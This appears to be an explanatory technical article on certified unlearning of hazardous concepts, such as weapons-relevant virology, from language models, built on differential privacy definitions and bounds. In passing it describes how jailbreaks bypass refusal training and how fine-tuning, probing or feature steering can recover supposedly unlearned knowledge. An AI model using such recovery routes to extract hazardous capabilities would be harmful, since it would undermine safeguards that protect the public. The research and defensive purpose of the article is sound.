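# Certified unlearning of hazardous concepts with guarantees from differential privacy

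## Hazardous concepts, model weights and differential privacy

Certified unlearning of hazardous concepts is the attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained AI model and prove mathematically that it is gone. A concept here is a body of knowledge or a capability, such as pathogen enhancement, that many training examples express. The usual candidate for the proof is differential privacy, a definition that the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork presented in 2006 to protect people whose records are in statistical databases. Applied to unlearning, it requires the edited model to be statistically almost indistinguishable from a model that never trained on the material.

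Language models learn from a large share of public writing, including virology papers, chemistry textbooks and write-ups of computer attacks. Most of this is harmless or useful, but some of it would help a person build a weapon. Developers can try to sort the material before training, but the training sets are too large for anyone to inspect item by item (Achille, Kearns and colleagues, 2024, *AI model disgorgement*).

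### Knowledge in the weights

A language model is a very long calculation that takes some text and predicts what comes next. The weights, or parameters, are the adjustable numbers in that calculation, and large models have hundreds of billions of them. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the model a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicted it, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. No step stores a fact in a particular place. A paragraph on influenza shifts a huge number of weights a little, and the model also uses those weights for grammar, arithmetic and recipes. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) therefore warn in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* against picturing a model as a database, because nobody can look up the entry for a fact and delete it.

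To test whether current unlearning methods change the weights that store the targeted knowledge, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, had to build models in which they chose those weights themselves. They trained models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of 1,200 fictional people, split the people into six groups, and let each group's data change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. Leading unlearning methods then stopped the models from producing the details, but mostly missed the weights that held them, and attacks could recover the details. When Boglioni and colleagues applied a simple method to the right weights, the erasure was strong and withstood the same attacks, but no one has identified the weights that store knowledge of virology in an ordinary model.

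*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and the algorithms fixed and varied only the model. With all three algorithms tested, removal did less damage in models that kept the unwanted knowledge more separate from the rest. This is a problem for biology, where the knowledge behind a weapon and the knowledge behind a vaccine have a lot in common.

### Refusing and not knowing

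Developers commonly train chat models to decline dangerous requests. The hazardous knowledge stays in the weights, however, and users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass the training. If a model lacked that knowledge, a jailbreak could not extract it.

Many methods described as unlearning are closer to refusal. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, explains that true removal often means changing all of a model's parameters, which is hard to do at scale and can make the model less useful, so many researchers settle for suppressing the output. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) shows mathematically that a model can retain information about a concept even when almost none appears in its output. It divides a model into a backbone, which turns the input into internal states, and a decoder, which turns those states into words. Changing the decoder alone can reduce the information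 about a concept in the output to nearly zero, but the information in the internal states depends only on the backbone and stays above a fixed positive amount however the decoder changes.

Experiments also support this, though they were done on image classifiers. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tested 12 unlearning methods. For each one, it located the internal features of a supposedly forgotten class and used them to steer the model during inference. For most of the methods, steering restored much of the model's lost ability to recognize the class.

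Whether a model lacks hazardous knowledge or only refuses to reveal it matters more when outsiders hold the weights. A company that serves its model over the internet can screen questions and answers, and it can block a user who keeps probing. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the word "unlearning", stresses that such filters leave the model itself unchanged. Once the company publishes the weights, it cannot recall the copies, and anyone can run the model without the filter, read its internal states and train it further. Refusal therefore protects very little after publication. Removing the knowledge protects more, but not permanently, because a user with the right documents can teach it to the model again.

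### From the right to be forgotten to weapons

Unlearning began with much smaller targets. Cao and Yang coined the term in their 2015 paper, *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. The European Union's highest court had recently recognized a "right to be forgotten", and by October 2014 Google had removed 171,183 links under the ruling. Cao and Yang wanted deletion to extend to whatever a system had computed from the deleted data. They wanted this to protect privacy and to repair security programs after attackers had slipped false samples into the training data. They also wanted to prevent annoyances like one in their own laboratory, where a member lent out a laptop and the borrower searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. News about the show kept arriving on the owner's phone even after the owner had deleted the search.

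Their method rewrites a learning algorithm so that it depends on the data only through a small number of sums. To forget a record, the system subtracts the record's share from each sum and recomputes the model. This took less than a second for a malware detector called Zozzle, while retraining took over a day. The method suits simple algorithms. Training a large neural network can't be reduced to a few sums in this way, because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the effect of one record mixes into everything that comes later.

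Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation motivated much of the research that followed. The article has applied since 2018 and lets people demand that companies erase their personal data. Researchers often interpret it as applying to trained models, though Bogen and colleagues note that this interpretation is still disputed.

Unlearning research turned to weapons with *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), whose initials stand for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The conference version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions. *ICCU* (2026), one of many later papers to use them, lists 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The questions are a proxy because a public list of questions about how to make smallpox would itself be a hazard. The experts who wrote the test asked instead about precursors and components of the dangerous material and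 closely related topics, such as reverse genetics, a set of techniques for reconstructing viruses. An unlearning method does well if it lowers a model's score on these questions without changing its scores on general tests.

According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge a malicious user needs, but a high score does not show that a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

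WMDP also changed what people ask unlearning to remove. A person who invokes Article 17 can point to particular records, but nobody can list every sentence that teaches virology. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate terms for the two kinds of request.

### Training as a random procedure

To prove that a model has lost something, one must first say what the model should have looked like without it. There is no single answer, because training involves chance. The random seed determines the initial weights and the order of the training text, so training on the same data with a different seed yields different final weights. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the possible results as a probability distribution over weights, A(D), defined by the learning algorithm A and the dataset D.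 Any actual model is a single draw from this distribution.

According to Achille and colleagues, slight disturbances in training can produce a model that behaves differently enough to break software built around the old one, even when the data are the same. Comparing two models' weights number by number therefore cannot show whether one of them has forgotten something, because two models trained on identical data would also fail that comparison. The edited model should instead look like a typical draw from the distribution of models trained without the material.

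Retraining from scratch achieves this by construction. The developer deletes the unwanted examples and trains again from the beginning, so the new model is drawn from the distribution of models trained without those examples. Researchers use such a model as the reference for judging methods that need less compute, and the results of that comparison depend on which examples the reference model's training left out.

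Training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters is expensive, and Boglioni and colleagues call retraining it for each removal infeasible. Developers can reduce the retraining needed by splitting the data into parts beforehand and training a separate small model on each, so that a deletion affects only one of them. Achille and colleagues report that, on a set of image tasks, a deletion then took as little as 0.3% of the work of full retraining, but the method led to more errors. It saves nothing when the unwanted data are in every part, as material on a subject as broad as virology probably would be.

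### Differential privacy and a noisy count

Differential privacy compares the same two situations, with the data and without them, but does not require the results to match exactly. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2013) gives the example of a Mr. X who is known to be in a medical database. An analyst asks how many people in the database carry the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X carry it. Each answer covers a large group, but subtracting the second from the first reveals whether Mr. X carries the trait.

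The remedy is to add random noise to each answer. Say that the true count is 120 if Mr. X carries the trait and 119 if he does not. These are two datasets that differ in one record, and the most that one record can change the answer, called the sensitivity, is 1. The standard choice of noise for a count, the Laplace distribution, has a sharp peak at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. With a true count c, the probability density of publishing the number x is

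(ε/2) · e^(−ε·|x − c|)

where ε (epsilon) is a positive number that the database's owner picks. Dividing the density for c = 120 by the density for c = 119 gives e^(ε·(|x − 119| − |x − 120|)). Since 119 and 120 are one apart, the difference in the inner bracket never exceeds 1. So whatever number comes out, it was at most e^ε times as likely with one diagnosis as with the other.

A small ε means strong protection and a poor count:

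| ε | Largest factor between the two cases | Average error in the count | Highest that a 50% suspicion about Mr. X can rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 10 | 52% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 1 | 73% |
| 5 | 148 | 0.2 | 99% |

*Interval Estimation for Binomial Proportions Under Differential Privacy* (2025) notes that the literature recommends an ε of about one or less, but that practitioners often use larger values for more accurate results. The US standards agency NIST publishes guidelines on differential privacy but offers no simple rule for balancing privacy against accuracy. The US Census Bureau and large technology companies have nonetheless used the method.

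The general definition, as *Differentially Private Confidence Intervals for Relative Risk and Odds Ratio* (2026) gives it, replaces the count with any randomized procedure M. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The extra term δ (delta), which some kinds of noise need, allows for rare failures. With bell-shaped Gaussian noise, the ratio between the two cases keeps growing as x moves into the tail, so no single ε bounds the ratio for every outcome, and δ allows for the improbable outcomes that exceed the bound. δ has to be tiny, because a procedure that published the entire database one time in a thousand, and otherwise nothing, would satisfy the definition with δ = 0.001.

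The guarantee also holds under post-processing, which means anything someone later does with the output without going back to the records. No arithmetic on the noisy count will reveal more about Mr. X. If the output is a set of model weights, the guarantee still holds when people prompt the model, probe its internal states or train it further on unrelated text. This is especially useful for weights that anyone can download.

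The inventors of differential privacy deliberately limited its definition, though. Dwork (2011) gives the example of Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. Her premiums rise whether or not the study included her data. Differential privacy does not count this as a breach, because it restricts only what Mary's record adds. Medical studies would be pointless if it also restricted what can be learned from the data as a whole.

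The danger of a hazardous concept lies in the general knowledge a model learns from its training data. If ten thousand papers explain a technique, a model can satisfy the guarantee for each paper separately and still have learned the technique thoroughly. A model can also forget a record and still handle it correctly. Achille and colleagues observe that a model which has forgotten one photograph of a dog should still label it a dog, because a model that never saw the photograph would do so. The guarantee can be extended to a group of records treated as one, but it weakens as the group grows. When δ is zero, the factor for a group of k records is e^(kε), which already exceeds 22,000 for ten records at ε = 1.

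### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Another way to look for a concept is by its meaning, using embeddings. An embedding is a vector, usually a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, that a model assigns to a text, an image or an internal state so that items with similar meanings lie close together. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors u and v match: cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths. It equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The vectors (1, 2) and (2, 4) score 1, although one is twice as long, while (1, 2) and (2, −1) score 0. Recommendation systems have long used cosine similarity to find similar items, and Cao and Yang worked out how to unlearn records from systems that use it. How well closeness reflects meaning depends on the material.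 Achille and colleagues consider distance a good approximation to perceived similarity for text, but two images can be numerically far apart and still look identical to a person.

Directions in embedding space can also carry meaning. Subtracting the embedding of a text without a concept from the embedding of the same text with it gives a vector that points roughly towards the concept. Checking whether supposedly clean material still points in that direction takes little compute and tests for the concept itself rather than a list of records, but it does not provide the kind of proof that differential privacy does. Can a guarantee designed for single records cover a concept that a model learns from thousands of documents? Where it cannot, can a test on embeddings replace it?

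## What the indistinguishability definition promises

Differential privacy compares one procedure run on two datasets, whereas certified unlearning compares two procedures. The first trains on all the data and then runs an unlearning algorithm, and the second trains without the unwanted examples from the start. The formal definition of certified unlearning requires both to produce almost the same distribution over models.

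Let D be the training set and S the forget set, meaning the examples that the developer hands over for removal. D \ S is everything else. A is the training algorithm. U is the unlearning algorithm, which takes the trained model A(D) along with S and D. In the form that Triantafillou and colleagues give, U achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every D, every S and every set R of possible weights,

Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D \ S) ∈ R] + δ

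and

Pr[A(D \ S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ.

A(D \ S) is the reference model. The probabilities cover the randomness of both training and unlearning, and ε and δ work as they do in differential privacy.

R can stand for anything that the weights determine, for example that the model answers a certain virology question correctly. Suppose 10% of retrained models answer it correctly. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, the probability that the unlearned model does so is at most 16.5% by the first inequality and at least 6.1% by the second.

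Differential privacy needs only one inequality, because D and D′ can swap places. Unlearning and retraining are different procedures, so the definition here has to state both directions. Suppose that retraining produces two kinds of model equally often, and that the unlearning algorithm always produces the first kind. No outcome is more than twice as likely after unlearning as after retraining, so the first inequality holds with e^ε = 2. But anyone who sees a model of the second kind knows that it did not come from the unlearning algorithm. Chien, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Langevin Unlearning*, object to an earlier one-sided definition for this reason. For hazardous knowledge the first inequality matters more, because it limits what the unlearned model can do.

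### Why closeness of weights is not enough

A definition that required only that the unlearned weights be close to the retrained ones would be too weak, because close weights can still reveal that an example was in the training data. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a linear model in which each weight depends on a single training example. The weight is nonzero if that example was in the data and zero otherwise. An unlearning method that shrinks the weight to 0.001 gets very close to the retrained model, but the weight still reveals that the example was there. Adding noise fixes this, because a retrained model with noise also has small nonzero weights.

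*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes the opposite problem, that a dishonest developer could leave a model untouched and present a plausible record of training it without the unwanted example. Each training step follows the average gradient of a small batch of examples, and quite different batches can have nearly the same average. Thudi and colleagues replaced batches that contained an unwanted example with batches that did not, and reproduced the training steps to within a small error. They conclude that unlearning is well defined only for algorithms, and that a developer has to show which algorithm it ran.

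The two inequalities describe what the algorithms U and A produce over many possible runs, so nobody can check them by examining one set of weights.

### What each definition compares the model with

Guo and colleagues call their version certified removal. It covers the removal of a single training example x and compares the result with plain retraining on D \ x. When δ = 0, the ratio between the two probabilities must stay between e^(−ε) and e^ε. Retraining from scratch satisfies this with ε = 0.

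A model trained with differential privacy also satisfies this definition without any unlearning step, because no single example can change the model much and so there is little to remove. Guo and colleagues point out that the reverse does not hold. A nearest-neighbor classifier, which keeps its training examples and labels a new item like the most similar one, is not differentially private, but the developer can remove an example's influence completely by deleting it from storage. The distinction is useful because differential privacy usually reduces accuracy a lot, even at large ε. It has to protect every example in advance, while an unlearning algorithm is given the specific examples to remove.

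*Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) quantifies this advantage for convex models, which are simple models where any local minimum of the training loss is also a global minimum. With n examples and d parameters, methods that rely on differential privacy alone can delete on the order of n/√d examples before accuracy suffers. An algorithm that takes the forget set into account can delete on the order of n/d^(1/4). With 10,000 parameters, and ignoring constants, these limits are a hundredth and a tenth of the data, respectively.

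*Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) also uses retraining as the reference, but requires only the published models to be indistinguishable. A publishing function, which typically adds noise, turns the internal model into the public one. The developer may keep a secret internal state that still contains traces of the deleted data. Neel and colleagues call unlearning perfect if the internal state must also be indistinguishable. The weaker version allows faster algorithms, but its guarantee fails if the internal state leaks. A certificate for a model with hazardous knowledge therefore depends on the developer keeping the files that produced the public weights secure.

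The definition covers a whole sequence of additions and deletions, but at each step it applies only to the current model. Standard deletion guarantees don't protect against an observer who has the models from before and after a deletion, because the difference between them can expose what the developer deleted. Certifying a later version also doesn't help a company that has already published the original weights, because copies of those weights still contain the hazardous knowledge.

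Sekhari and colleagues change the reference. They compare the unlearned model with the output of the same unlearning algorithm when it starts from a model trained on D \ S and receives an empty list of deletions. Leaving out some stored statistics about the data, they compare U(A(D), S) with U(A(D \ S), ∅). If U adds noise, it adds noise to both models. The original training can then be free of noise, so a developer who never receives a deletion request loses no accuracy. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) adopted this version for that reason.

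A drawback is that the reference may no longer resemble an ordinary retrained model. An algorithm that ignores its input and always returns the same useless weights satisfies this definition with ε = δ = 0, but it would fail a comparison with plain retraining. Sekhari and colleagues therefore set a separate requirement for accuracy, which even exact deletion can violate. For example, suppose a model estimates a coin's chance of heads as the average of 100 flips, 50 of them heads. If someone requests the deletion of 20 heads, exact deletion produces a worse estimate of 30 out of 80, or 37.5%.

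Recent work on neural networks loosens the reference further. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) uses a definition that requires only that there be one reference algorithm that, for every forget set S, receives only D \ S and produces output indistinguishable from the unlearned model. Because the reference algorithm never receives S, its output cannot depend on S, and the removal is as real as before. But a developer who wants to know what an attacker could do with the unlearned model must test that reference algorithm. Results for an ordinary retrained model do not carry over unless the reference algorithm is ordinary retraining.

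Papers even define "without the data" differently. Chien and colleagues work with datasets of equal size, so they erase an example by replacing it with another. They train the reference model on the dataset that includes the replacement.

### Rényi unlearning

Chien and colleagues also measure the distance between the two distributions differently. The (ε, δ) definition caps the ratio of probabilities apart from an allowance. Rényi divergence takes an average of the ratio, raised to a power α greater than 1. For distributions P and Q it is

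D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln E_Q[(P(x)/Q(x))^α],

where E_Q is the average over outcomes x drawn from Q. The larger α is, the more the outcomes with an extreme ratio count. An algorithm achieves (α, ε_R)-Rényi unlearning if the divergence between the unlearned and the retrained model is at most ε_R in both directions. This quantity is convenient in proofs, because Chien and colleagues can show that it shrinks exponentially as noisy unlearning steps accumulate.

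To compare such a result with other certificates, one has to convert it. *Certified Machine Unlearning via Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) gives the formula:

ε = ε_R + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1).

The second term can be much larger than the first, so a Rényi figure is not very informative without its α. For example, with ε_R = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, ε is about 0.22 if the proof holds for α = 101, 1.25 for α = 11, and 11.6 for α = 2. The last value allows a ratio of more than 100,000, even though ε_R = 0.1 looks like an excellent certificate.

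### What an observer could tell

The definition can also be stated equivalently in terms of guessing. Suppose an observer receives a set of weights and must decide whether they come from the unlearning algorithm or from the reference. The observer can raise a false alarm by calling a reference model unlearned, or miss by calling an unlearned model a reference. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013) prove in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* that (ε, δ)-differential privacy holds exactly when every guessing rule satisfies two limits on these error rates. The same reasoning works for unlearning.

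Let R be the set of weights that the observer would call unlearned. The false alarm rate F is the probability that the reference model falls in R. The miss rate M is the probability that the unlearned model falls outside it, so the unlearned model is in R with probability 1 − M. Putting these into the first inequality gives 1 − M ≤ e^ε · F + δ. The second inequality, applied to the weights outside R, gives 1 − F ≤ e^ε · M + δ. Adding the two and rearranging,

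F + M ≥ 2(1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε).

A test's two error rates sum to 1 if it guesses by coin toss and to 0 if it is perfect. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, the sum is at least 0.54, so a balanced test is wrong at least about 27% of the time in each direction. At ε = 5 the minimum sum is 0.013, which permits an almost perfect test. The bound holds even for an observer with unlimited computing power who knows the training data, the forget set and both algorithms.

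The sum leaves out some detail. For an observer who wants very few false alarms, the first inequality sets a much tighter limit. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, a test with a 1% false alarm rate can recognize at most 2.7% of unlearned models. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) replaces the single pair (ε, δ) with a curve that gives the lowest possible miss rate for each false alarm rate. Two bell curves one standard deviation apart show why this can matter. The best balanced test is wrong 31% of the time in each direction, so by that measure they are harder to tell apart than ε = 1 requires. But a test with a 1% false alarm rate catches about 9%, more than three times the 2.7% limit. A certificate based on Gaussian noise can therefore look strong on average but be weaker for rare events, and a successful attempt to extract hazardous knowledge should be a rare event.

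*Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2024) defines a game in which an attacker has the unlearned model and sees examples from either the forget set or a test set unused in training. The attacker's advantage is the difference in how often it gives a particular answer in the two cases, and it ranges from 0 for guessing to 1 for always telling them apart. Against a retrained model, the advantage is always 0. Against a certified model, it is at most 2 · (1 − 2(1 − δ)/(e^ε + 1)). This bound is 0.92 at ε = 1 and exceeds 1 above ε ≈ 1.1, where it no longer limits the advantage.

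Attacks can still fail when ε is large. Tu and colleagues trained image classifiers with differential privacy at ε between 50 and 600 and ran no unlearning step. The attacks they tried reached an advantage of at most 0.07, compared with about 0.41 for a classifier trained without differential privacy. They attribute some of the attackers' poor results to the weakness of current attacks. Developers want a certificate to settle whether a better attack exists, and a certificate with a large ε does not settle it.

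### What happens after release

The main attraction of the definition is that it survives post-processing, which follows almost directly from the phrase "every set R". Take any attack, such as a week of fine-tuning, and collect all the weights on which it would succeed. That collection is itself a set R, so the two inequalities already cover it. If the attack involves chance, the argument applies to each possible sequence of random choices and therefore to their average. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, state the result for arbitrary functions, random or not. For any attack,

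Pr[success on the unlearned model] ≤ e^ε · Pr[success on the reference model] + δ.

The definition does not depend on a list of known jailbreaks, so its guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, which empirical tests of unlearning cannot provide.

Kairouz and colleagues require that the later result depend on the data only through the released output. For unlearning, this means the attacker must have no other trace of the original training run, such as the original weights or a secret internal state. The attacker may have the documents in the forget set, because an attack can use them on either model.

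If an attack succeeds on 1% of attempts against the reference model, a certificate with ε = 1 allows it to succeed on up to about 2.7% of attempts against the unlearned model. The table gives the highest success rate that the two inequalities together permit when δ = 0.

| ε | e^ε | Reference: 0.1% | Reference: 1% | Reference: 10% | Reference: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.11% | 1.1% | 11.1% | 54.8% |
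| 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.16% | 1.6% | 16.5% | 69.7% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.27% | 2.7% | 27.2% | 81.6% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 0.74% | 7.4% | 73.9% | 93.2% |
| 5 | 148 | 14.8% | 99.3% | 99.4% | 99.7% |

At ε = 5 the factor is 148, so an attack that works 1% of the time on the reference model may work practically every time on the unlearned one. For most purposes, such a certificate provides no useful guarantee. It is useful only against attacks that would almost never work on the reference model. For example, if an attack has a one in a million chance of working on the reference model, its chance of working on the unlearned model is at most about one in 6,700.

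For attacks that rare, δ can matter more than ε. With δ = 0.00001 and ε = 1, the limit for the one-in-a-million attack is about 13 in a million, and 10 of those come from δ. An algorithm can retrain from scratch but release the original model with probability δ, like the procedure that occasionally publishes a whole database, and still satisfy the definition with ε = 0. So δ has to be smaller than the chance of disaster the developer would accept.

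The percentages in the table are the chance that an attacker's whole campaign succeeds, counting every attempt. If one prompt has a 1% chance of success and the attacker sends 1,000 independent prompts, at least one will almost certainly work on the reference model, and the certificate then allows the same on the unlearned model. ε does not grow with the number of prompts, because all of them are post-processing of a single release.

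The differential privacy guarantee weakens with each further release. Kairouz and colleagues recall the basic rule that k runs of an (ε, δ)-differentially private procedure, each with fresh randomness, are together (kε, kδ)-private. Three releases at ε = 1 can raise the factor from 2.7 to 20. Ordinary unlearning certificates cover only one model at a time, so they do not provide even this weaker guarantee. Neel and colleagues get a guarantee of (2ε, 2δ) for the models before and after a deletion only because their method adds new noise to each published model.

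Hsu and colleagues argue that certified models can still leak in another way. They made imperceptible changes to images from the forget set and looked for altered images that the unlearned model recognized but the retrained one did not. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, they found such residual knowledge for over 7% of the forget set, and it appeared across the existing unlearning methods they tested. This is a good reason to test more than the original examples, but it doesn't contradict the post-processing result. The certificate compares two distributions of models, and two models retrained with different seeds also disagree about some altered images. The certificate would be violated only if, over many runs, the unlearned models recognized such images more often than e^ε and δ permit.

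### A promise relative to the reference

Every number in the table is based on how well an attack works on the reference model, and the definition does not limit that. If fine-tuning the reference model on virology papers teaches it the technique, the same attack can work on the unlearned model without violating the guarantee. Retraining from scratch would give no more protection against this attack.

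The reference model's knowledge before any attack also depends on which examples its training left out. Triantafillou and colleagues stress that this kind of unlearning removes only the knowledge added by training on the forget set, so the unlearned model may still handle those examples correctly, like the model that unlearned one photograph of a dog.

The second inequality even requires the unlearned model to keep such knowledge. Suppose the reference model scores 60% on a test of hazardous virology, averaged over training runs. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the unlearned model's average score must lie between about 56% and 64%. A developer who pushes it down to 25% violates the certificate against plain retraining, even though the model now looks safer. Under the looser definition that Sarmasarkar and colleagues use, the certificate can still hold, because the developer may use as the reference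 a retrained model that went through the same suppression. But the certificate then allows an attack that undoes the suppression to succeed about as often on the unlearned model as on that reference.

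## From a list of records to a concept

Every certificate described so far requires the developer to supply a forget set. For a concept such as pathogen enhancement, the developer usually has only some of the documents that teach it, so the standard definition compares the unlearned model with one that was still trained on the rest of them. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that removing a concept is a separate problem and needs a different reference model.

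The argument starts from the difference between training and learning. Training reduces a model's error on a finite set of examples, while learning reduces its expected error on the whole distribution those examples came from, including cases the model has never seen. Record removal reverses training on the forget set, but concept removal has to reverse learning, so it must also apply to cases outside the forget set.

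Their Definition 4.1 makes this more precise. Let S_full be the full concept set, meaning every example in the training data D that expresses the concept. The forget set S contains some representative examples from it. An unlearning algorithm U achieves concept removal if the distribution of

U(A(D), S, D) is indistinguishable from that of A(D \ S_full).

For record removal, the reference is A(D \ S) instead. The algorithm receives the same inputs in both cases, but for concept removal it has to match a model that depends on examples it has not received.

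Triantafillou and colleagues call this a sketch and leave open how to measure indistinguishability. Using ε and δ as before would give

Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D \ S_full) ∈ R] + δ

and the same inequality with the two models swapped. Proving this is much harder than proving record removal, because an incomplete forget set does not determine the concept. Fifty papers on making influenza more transmissible are a sample of that technique, but also of influenza research and of virology as a whole. Each of these has its own full concept set and its own reference model, and a single output cannot match all of them if they differ much. A proof therefore needs an extra assumption about how the forget set relates to the full concept set.

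Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that classifies shapes. The forget set contains two circles and a star. After these records are removed, the model still recognizes the two circles because the training data contain several other circles, but it gets the star wrong because few other stars remain. After the concept "being a circle or a star" is removed, the model gets every circle and star wrong and all other shapes right.

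### Memorization and cross-influence

Two quantities explain why the circles survive and the star does not. The memorization score of a training example, which the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman introduced in 2020, measures how much the model's success on that example depends on having trained on it. For example i, with input x_i and label y_i, it is

Pr[f(x_i) = y_i] for f drawn from A(D), minus Pr[f(x_i) = y_i] for f drawn from A(D \ {x_i}).

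If the training data contain a photograph of a cat labeled "chair", a model may reproduce that label 95% of the time when trained on the photograph and 1% of the time when trained without it, which gives a score of 0.94. An ordinary photograph of a cat scores close to zero, because the model would recognize the cat even without training on that photograph.

Cross-influence applies the same subtraction to a different example j, measuring how much training on example i helps the model with example j. If the forget set has little memorization and little cross-influence, removing its records leaves the model as it was. If memorization is high and cross-influence is low, removal makes the model fail only on the forget set. If both are high, the model also gets worse at examples outside the forget set.

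Record removal can therefore affect a broad ability. *Position* describes a model trained without permission on another company's worked solutions to mathematical problems. If those solutions improved its general reasoning, an algorithm that matches the retrained model has to remove that improvement, so making the model refuse the original problems would not be enough.

By contrast, documents that teach a widely published technique usually have low memorization scores, because other documents teach the same thing. Adding up the scores of individual documents also doesn't give the effect of removing them together. If a training set contains two identical papers and nothing else on their subject, each may score zero because the other copy makes up for its absence, yet removing both would eliminate the knowledge. A developer who tests documents one at a time could conclude that none of them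 matters.

### When the two goals coincide

If the forget set contains the full concept set, S and S_full are the same, and so are the two reference models. The standard definition then applies to concepts unchanged, as do the results the previous section derived from it. Triantafillou and colleagues mention only one other case where the goals coincide, in which removing part of the set destroys the whole concept, and they do not expect this in practice.

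In image classification, labels define the concept, so a developer can remove the class "cat" by deleting every image with that label. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) found that even in this clear-cut case, existing methods failed to match a model retrained without the deleted images. They lowered the probability of the forgotten class but neglected the other classes. When shown a cat, a model that never trained on cats gives some classes more probability than others, and would probably favor "dog". An attack that used the probabilities of neighboring classes could therefore distinguish the unlearned model from a retrained one. The paper's own method imitates the retrained model's guesses. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the gap to retrained models under this attack by 46% compared with the best earlier method.

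A complete forget set is rarer for language models. Researchers often work with models that other organizations trained, so they do not know which documents the model learned the concept from. Triantafillou and colleagues note that the forget set may not be part of the training data at all. In that case D \ S is D, and the standard definition requires the algorithm to reproduce the original model, including its hazardous knowledge.

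Such a request can also damage the model. *Confess What You Know* (2026) examined forget sets that mixed memorized data with data the language model had never seen. It unlearned them with gradient ascent, which reverses the usual training step to make the model worse at predicting the forget set. Most of the harm to the model's other abilities came from the unseen data.

### A private model that knows the concept

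Removing a record and removing a concept differ most for a model trained with differential privacy. Guo and colleagues observed that removing one record from such a model requires no change. But the model may have learned the concept perfectly from the records together, and removing the concept would then require changing the model substantially.

Google's VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters, shows this in practice. According to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), all of its initial training satisfied ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). The team prompted the model with 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and detected no memorized text in its continuations. Yet VaultGemma correctly answered 11% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general knowledge quiz. A similar model without differential privacy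 answered 40%, and the older GPT-2 answered 6%.

Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain the result in a blog post also titled *VaultGemma*. The model essentially does not learn a fact that appears in only one sequence, but it can generally supply a fact if many sequences contain information about it. This is good for privacy, since a person's medical history is likely to be in few sequences. But a well-documented laboratory technique, like the capital of France, is likely to be in many, so the model can generally supply it.

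Privacy researchers had argued about this long before anyone applied it to hazardous knowledge. In their post *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, Mittal, Liu and Chakraborty used friendships to infer people's locations from differentially private answers. They concluded that the guarantee assumes independent records and breaks when records are related. Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, objected in the comments that the guarantee holds whether or not the records are related, but hides only the data that come "from" a person and not everything "about" that person. Triantafillou and colleagues cite a longer blog post that McSherry wrote on the subject in August 2016.

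The two sides also discussed genetic databases. A person can withdraw their genome, but a close relative's genome may still reveal much of what it contained. Mittal and colleagues saw this as a reason for a stronger definition. McSherry answered that the person's own contribution had revealed nothing, and that it was an open ethical question whether anyone may suppress a relative's data to keep that information secret. Hazardous documents are related in the same way, because those left in the training data can reveal what the deleted ones contained. The developer can remove these too without overriding a relative's wish to take part.

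### What a large group costs

When δ is zero, the guarantee of differential privacy weakens from ε for a single record to kε for a group of k records. Two datasets that differ in k records are k single-record changes apart, and each change can multiply the probability of any output by up to e^ε.

This guarantee quickly becomes useless for a concept. With ε = 0.01 for each document, one document can change the probability of any outcome by about 1%, which is much stricter than VaultGemma's guarantee. A concept that appears in 100,000 documents then has ε = 1,000. The factor e^1000 has 435 digits, so the inequality can hold even if the model retains all the information in the documents.

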